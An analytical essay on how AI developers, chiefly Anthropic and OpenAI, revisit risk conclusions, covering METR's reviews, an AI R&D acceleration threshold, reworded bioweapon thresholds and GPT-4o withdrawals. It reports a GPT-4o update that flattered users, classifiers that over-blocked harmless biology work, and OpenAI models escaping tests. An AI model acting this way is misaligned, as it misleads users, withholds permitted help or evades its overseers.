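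The decision was contested inside Anthropic, with senior people on both sides, according to a review the company published. Anthropic had given an instance of Mythos 5, a later and stronger model, access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented anything. The review took 24 minutes. It described the section as candid overall but one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports", partly because a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had repeatedly failed. It also objected that Anthropic had redacted one of the most informative incidents about the models' alignment. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published the draft without resolving them.

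As a reviewer, Mythos 5 had better access than most outsiders get but much less independence. METR, which reviewed the same section, was more independent but had less access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the text and called their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but didn't, and it redacted nothing. METR expects different terms in future.

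### Whether a conclusion may outlive its argument

METR found in May that the survey of 16 employees used in the February section on automated research could not establish that the risk was very low. It still accepted that conclusion, based on later evidence.

Keeping a conclusion after its original evidence fails is not improper in principle. A bad argument can have a true conclusion, and Kelly and McDermid's procedure for repairing a safety case allows engineers to replace failed evidence with better evidence. But people who like a conclusion will usually find something else to support it, as the Ministry of Defence did with the Nimrod's 30 years of flying.

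New evidence supports a risk conclusion only if it would have looked different had the conclusion been false. METR relied on its own tests and on the lack of public reports of Claude Opus 4.6 automating any important field of research. The lack of reports resembles the Nimrod's clean record, but it is much stronger evidence. If a publicly available model could do all the work of a research field, thousands of users would have had a reason to try it, and some would have reported their success publicly within weeks.

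The same silence is poor evidence about whether a model merely speeds up research, the possibility that METR had accused Anthropic of overlooking. A company whose researchers were working twice as fast would know it from internal records, but outsiders might see only somewhat better products. The February conclusion could therefore hold for full automation while leaving open the more pressing question of whether the model sped up research, which was the question that mattered by August.

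The replacement argument was more credible because it came from the reviewer, METR, which had no product to protect. Readers would have had less reason to believe Anthropic if it had simply announced that later experience had confirmed its conclusion. METR also told readers to rely on its review of the original text rather than the updated version, which keeps the failure of the original argument on record even though the conclusion was right.

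### How fast research was going, from August to November

By August, Anthropic's most concrete tests of research ability no longer registered improvements, and the company said it was less confident in its assessment than before, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Model 2, an unreleased model that Anthropic uses internally, had a larger lead over Mythos 5 on some measures than on others. On the company's general capability index it was about 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz equates with a month of progress. On a test of how well models can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8 per cent against Mythos 5's 50.3.

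Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, one step above its February rating of "very low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a summary for security specialists, incorrectly describes the rating as unchanged.

The safety policy that took effect in July contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects that overall progress in capabilities is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and that the speed-up is plausibly due to AI rather than, say, more computing power. Cotra works at METR but had no part in its assessment of Anthropic.

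Anthropic said in the public version of the August report that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), its central estimate was just under two, and the company thought this more likely too high than too low but also called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

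METR then spent eleven weeks on the question, from August to October, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and use of AI. METR took no payment. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results:

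| Measure | Speed relative to March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's capability index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, under other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The public can therefore check the index but not most of that evidence. Unreleased models also affect the result. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who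 looked only at public models could still see a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change of pace.

Doubling overall progress requires much more than doubling researchers' output. Capabilities depend on computing power as well as better methods, so Cotra estimates that methods would have to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. After allowing for the easiest ideas being found first, she arrives at about ten times, which is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report. Each step rests on a simple model, and she calls the answer very uncertain.

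In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as its assessment, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Earlier that week, Anthropic had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thought METR's figures showed that the company had already met it. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended share-sale filing that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

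The policy covers expected as well as observed acceleration, so a company that acts on a forecast is using an early warning as it should. But because it relied on a forecast, Anthropic also did not have to say that its August statement had been wrong, or had been out of date within weeks. Expected progress, like the trial that led Merck to withdraw Vioxx, is a new fact that a company can cite as the reason for a revision instead of an earlier error.

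The more basic problem with the August wording is that it compared a central estimate with the threshold. If METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is treated as a rough probability distribution, the chance that the true figure is above two is between 35 and 55 per cent. An early-warning threshold should trigger well before the danger is more likely than not to have arrived, for the same reason that a 42 per cent chance of a faulty valve was enough to reopen a safety case. It also matters whether AI must supply the whole doubling. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of an acceleration from 1 to 1.9, then AI alone brought the pace to about 1.7.

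This was a reopening, and the three months between the August report and the announcement were fairly short by the standards of reactors and medicines. Anthropic had also given access to people who were likely to disagree with it. But three months is still a long time if AI now makes a year's progress in six months.

### Changing the criterion instead of the conclusion

New evidence can show that a model exceeds a risk threshold its developer set earlier. The developer can then acknowledge this or change the threshold. Anthropic has a separate risk category for novel chemical and biological weapons that could do far more damage than anything like COVID-19. In February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet give useful help to well-resourced attackers, and rated the risk as low "but with substantial uncertainty".

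This changed with Mythos 5, when Anthropic wrote in the document published with the model that without safeguards it "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Between the February and August reports, the company also reworded the threshold for this category. According to The Next Web, the old version covered AI that could "significantly help" such attackers, while the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In August, Anthropic said that its models might give relevant attackers significant uplift but did not meet the new threshold, although on a plain reading they would have met the old one.

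The new wording is defensible. A good textbook or a search engine significantly helps a weapons programme, so the old test might have caught a great deal that makes no difference to the outcome. A shortage of people who know how to do the work stops most would-be attackers, and a test aimed at that shortage is closer to the danger. Mowshowitz accepts that a model substituting for experts is a reasonable main scenario, but he worries that a threshold limited to it will miss other routes, such as a model that makes a team of existing experts several times more productive.

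His larger objection is about timing. He argues that companies must be able to relax their rules sometimes, because a company that never could would write only weak ones. But relaxing a rule should require much stronger justification when a model is about to cross a threshold, because that is when people are best at finding reasons why the threshold was wrong. He would like developers to honour a threshold even if they now think it is mistaken and keeping to it requires a real sacrifice. He now expects AI companies to change any threshold that a seemingly harmless model crosses, and also to act on an obvious danger that doesn't reach a threshold.

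The limits at Hunterston B raised the same problem, but there a regulator could refuse a new limit. Anthropic needed nobody's permission to change its threshold, and its models stayed in use. But it did disclose that the models might give significant uplift, so readers can work out the result under the old wording. A developer that changes a threshold could always publish the result under both versions. This takes almost no extra work and makes a convenient change easy to see.

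Anthropic rewrote its threshold for automated research in the same period. The change was not convenient for the company, which announced within four months that it had met the new threshold. Rewording a threshold is therefore weak evidence of bad faith by itself.

The company also relaxed a safeguard. Claude Fable 5, the general-use counterpart of Mythos 5, has classifiers that restrict what it will do in biology, and at first these blocked many harmless requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company rewrote the rules defining forbidden content, with detailed exceptions for benign uses. It consulted internal and external experts and retrained the classifier on new examples. It then checked that the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful content and on research with dangerous uses.

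A hypothetical example shows why this is done. Suppose 100 of every 10 million biology requests are dangerous, and a classifier blocks 99 of those along with 5 per cent of the harmless ones. It would block about 500,000 legitimate requests to stop 99 dangerous ones. If retraining cuts wrongful blocks to 1 per cent, about 400,000 more legitimate requests are answered. But if the classifier now catches only 97 dangerous requests, the number it misses has tripled from one to three. "Generally" could describe either result, so it would be useful to publish the rate of missed dangerous requests before and after retraining.

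Relaxing a safeguard is also a way of reopening a safety case, and developers need little encouragement to do it. Biologists complain when a safeguard blocks their work, but users who wanted a dangerous answer don't report receiving one.

### Two attempts to withdraw GPT-4o

A developer can act quickly when an update is easy to withdraw, as OpenAI did in April 2025. On 25 April it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, so it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. Users posted examples over the weekend, and by 28 April OpenAI had begun to restore the previous version. The update had done well in the company's standard tests and in trials with users, although some expert testers had felt something was slightly off. OpenAI later said it should have listened to them.

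Almost everything favoured a quick reversal. Anyone could see the fault by asking the model a question, and OpenAI had the earlier version ready to restore. No one had had time to become attached to the new version, and keeping it would have embarrassed OpenAI far more than admitting the mistake.

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users objected, some of whom described the old model as a friend or a daily support, and within days the company restored it for paying subscribers. It stayed available in ChatGPT until February 2026. OpenAI said that by then only about 0.1 per cent of users were choosing it on a given day.

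OpenAI did not present the August removal of GPT-4o as a safety measure, so its decision to restore the model is not evidence that it refused to act on a danger. The episode does show that users could resist a withdrawal made for safety reasons, because the warmth that may worry a safety team also makes users fight to keep the model. Carmakers seldom face this resistance, because drivers do not usually want to keep a defective ignition switch. The update that OpenAI withdrew in April had been in full use for about three days, while GPT-4o had been available for over a year. This suggests that a developer with doubts about a model's effect on its users should act early.

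### What other developers have published

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have not published anything that closely matches Anthropic's corrected rating. The Next Web found no rival that had disclosed anything comparable about its own safeguards. OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from tests, and Axios reported in August that it was slowing the release of a model called Astra because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. Neither action revised a published risk conclusion. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came out of a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but it was an outsider's assessment of whether AI agents might operate beyond their developers' control.

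Lock-in is one possible explanation for this silence, but an outsider cannot distinguish it from several others. A developer may have looked for similar gaps and found none, found one and fixed it without saying so, or never looked. It may also publish its assessments model by model and so have no regular occasion to revisit an old one. Anthropic's record looks worse than its rivals' partly because Anthropic publishes more.

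Anthropic says it disclosed its failures partly so that other developers would check for the same ones. OpenAI's disclosures had already led Anthropic to do this kind of checking. Outsiders can now ask a company whether it has checked that its classifiers run on contractors' traffic, and what it found. This is a better question than whether the company has revised anything.

### What reopening costs an AI developer

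AI developers can fix faults more easily than companies that run reactors or airliners. Anthropic restored its classifiers without recalling anything, and OpenAI replaced a model for all its users in about a day. Developers have little reason to avoid looking for faults when the likely remedy is a patch.

The trouble starts when the remedy might be to withdraw the model. Most of that cost arises only if the review confirms the fault, so the threshold has to allow for it. If a review costs *C*, the remedy costs *W*, and the fault would otherwise cost the decision-maker *L*, reopening is worthwhile when the probability of error is above

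*C* / (*L* − *W*).

Suppose that a review costs 5 million and a fault would do 2 billion of damage, of which the developer would bear 500 million.

| Remedy if the review confirms the fault | Cost of the remedy to the developer (millions) | Private threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A patch | 10 | 1% |
| Withdrawal for a month | 400 | 5% |
| Withdrawal for a month, with a rival ready to take the customers | 480 | 25% |
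| Permanent withdrawal | 600 | None, because the developer would rather not know |

Society's threshold for reopening a case hardly changes. If a month without the model costs users 100 million in inconvenience, the threshold is about 0.3 per cent, since most of the revenue the developer loses goes to its competitors. The developer's own threshold stays low until the cost of the remedy approaches the loss it expects to bear, then rises steeply. Revenue, competitors and attached users all raise it. The figures are invented, but the example suggests that a company can be sincerely open about small faults but not about large ones.

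Competitive pressure applies even to a model that no customer uses. If the danger is that AI speeds up research too much, the remedy is for the developer to use its own best models less, but it would then fall behind companies that do not cut back. One analyst told Axios that if other leading developers slowed down while Anthropic kept working internally, Anthropic would probably be the first to build artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people across most kinds of work. Anthropic could likewise argue that if it paused alone, a rival would probably be first.

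Some pressures favor disclosure. A company selling shares can be sued for hiding a serious risk from investors, and Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold. In the same filing, it warned that its models might develop too fast for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to the Associated Press article *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026). Lawyers who might have advised silence about a product defect would probably have advised disclosure here.

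None of this helps much once a developer has released a model's weights for anyone to download. The developer can delete its own copy and publish a warning, but it cannot recall other people's copies or make them install a patch. If nine-tenths of the 2 billion in damage came from such copies, reopening the case could save at most 200 million, however strong the evidence. A review would still be worth its 5 million cost at any probability above 2.5 per cent, and it might stop the developer from releasing the next model with the same fault. But finding the fault after release would prevent much less damage than finding it before, so the developer of an open model has to do much of the checking before release that other developers can leave until afterwards.
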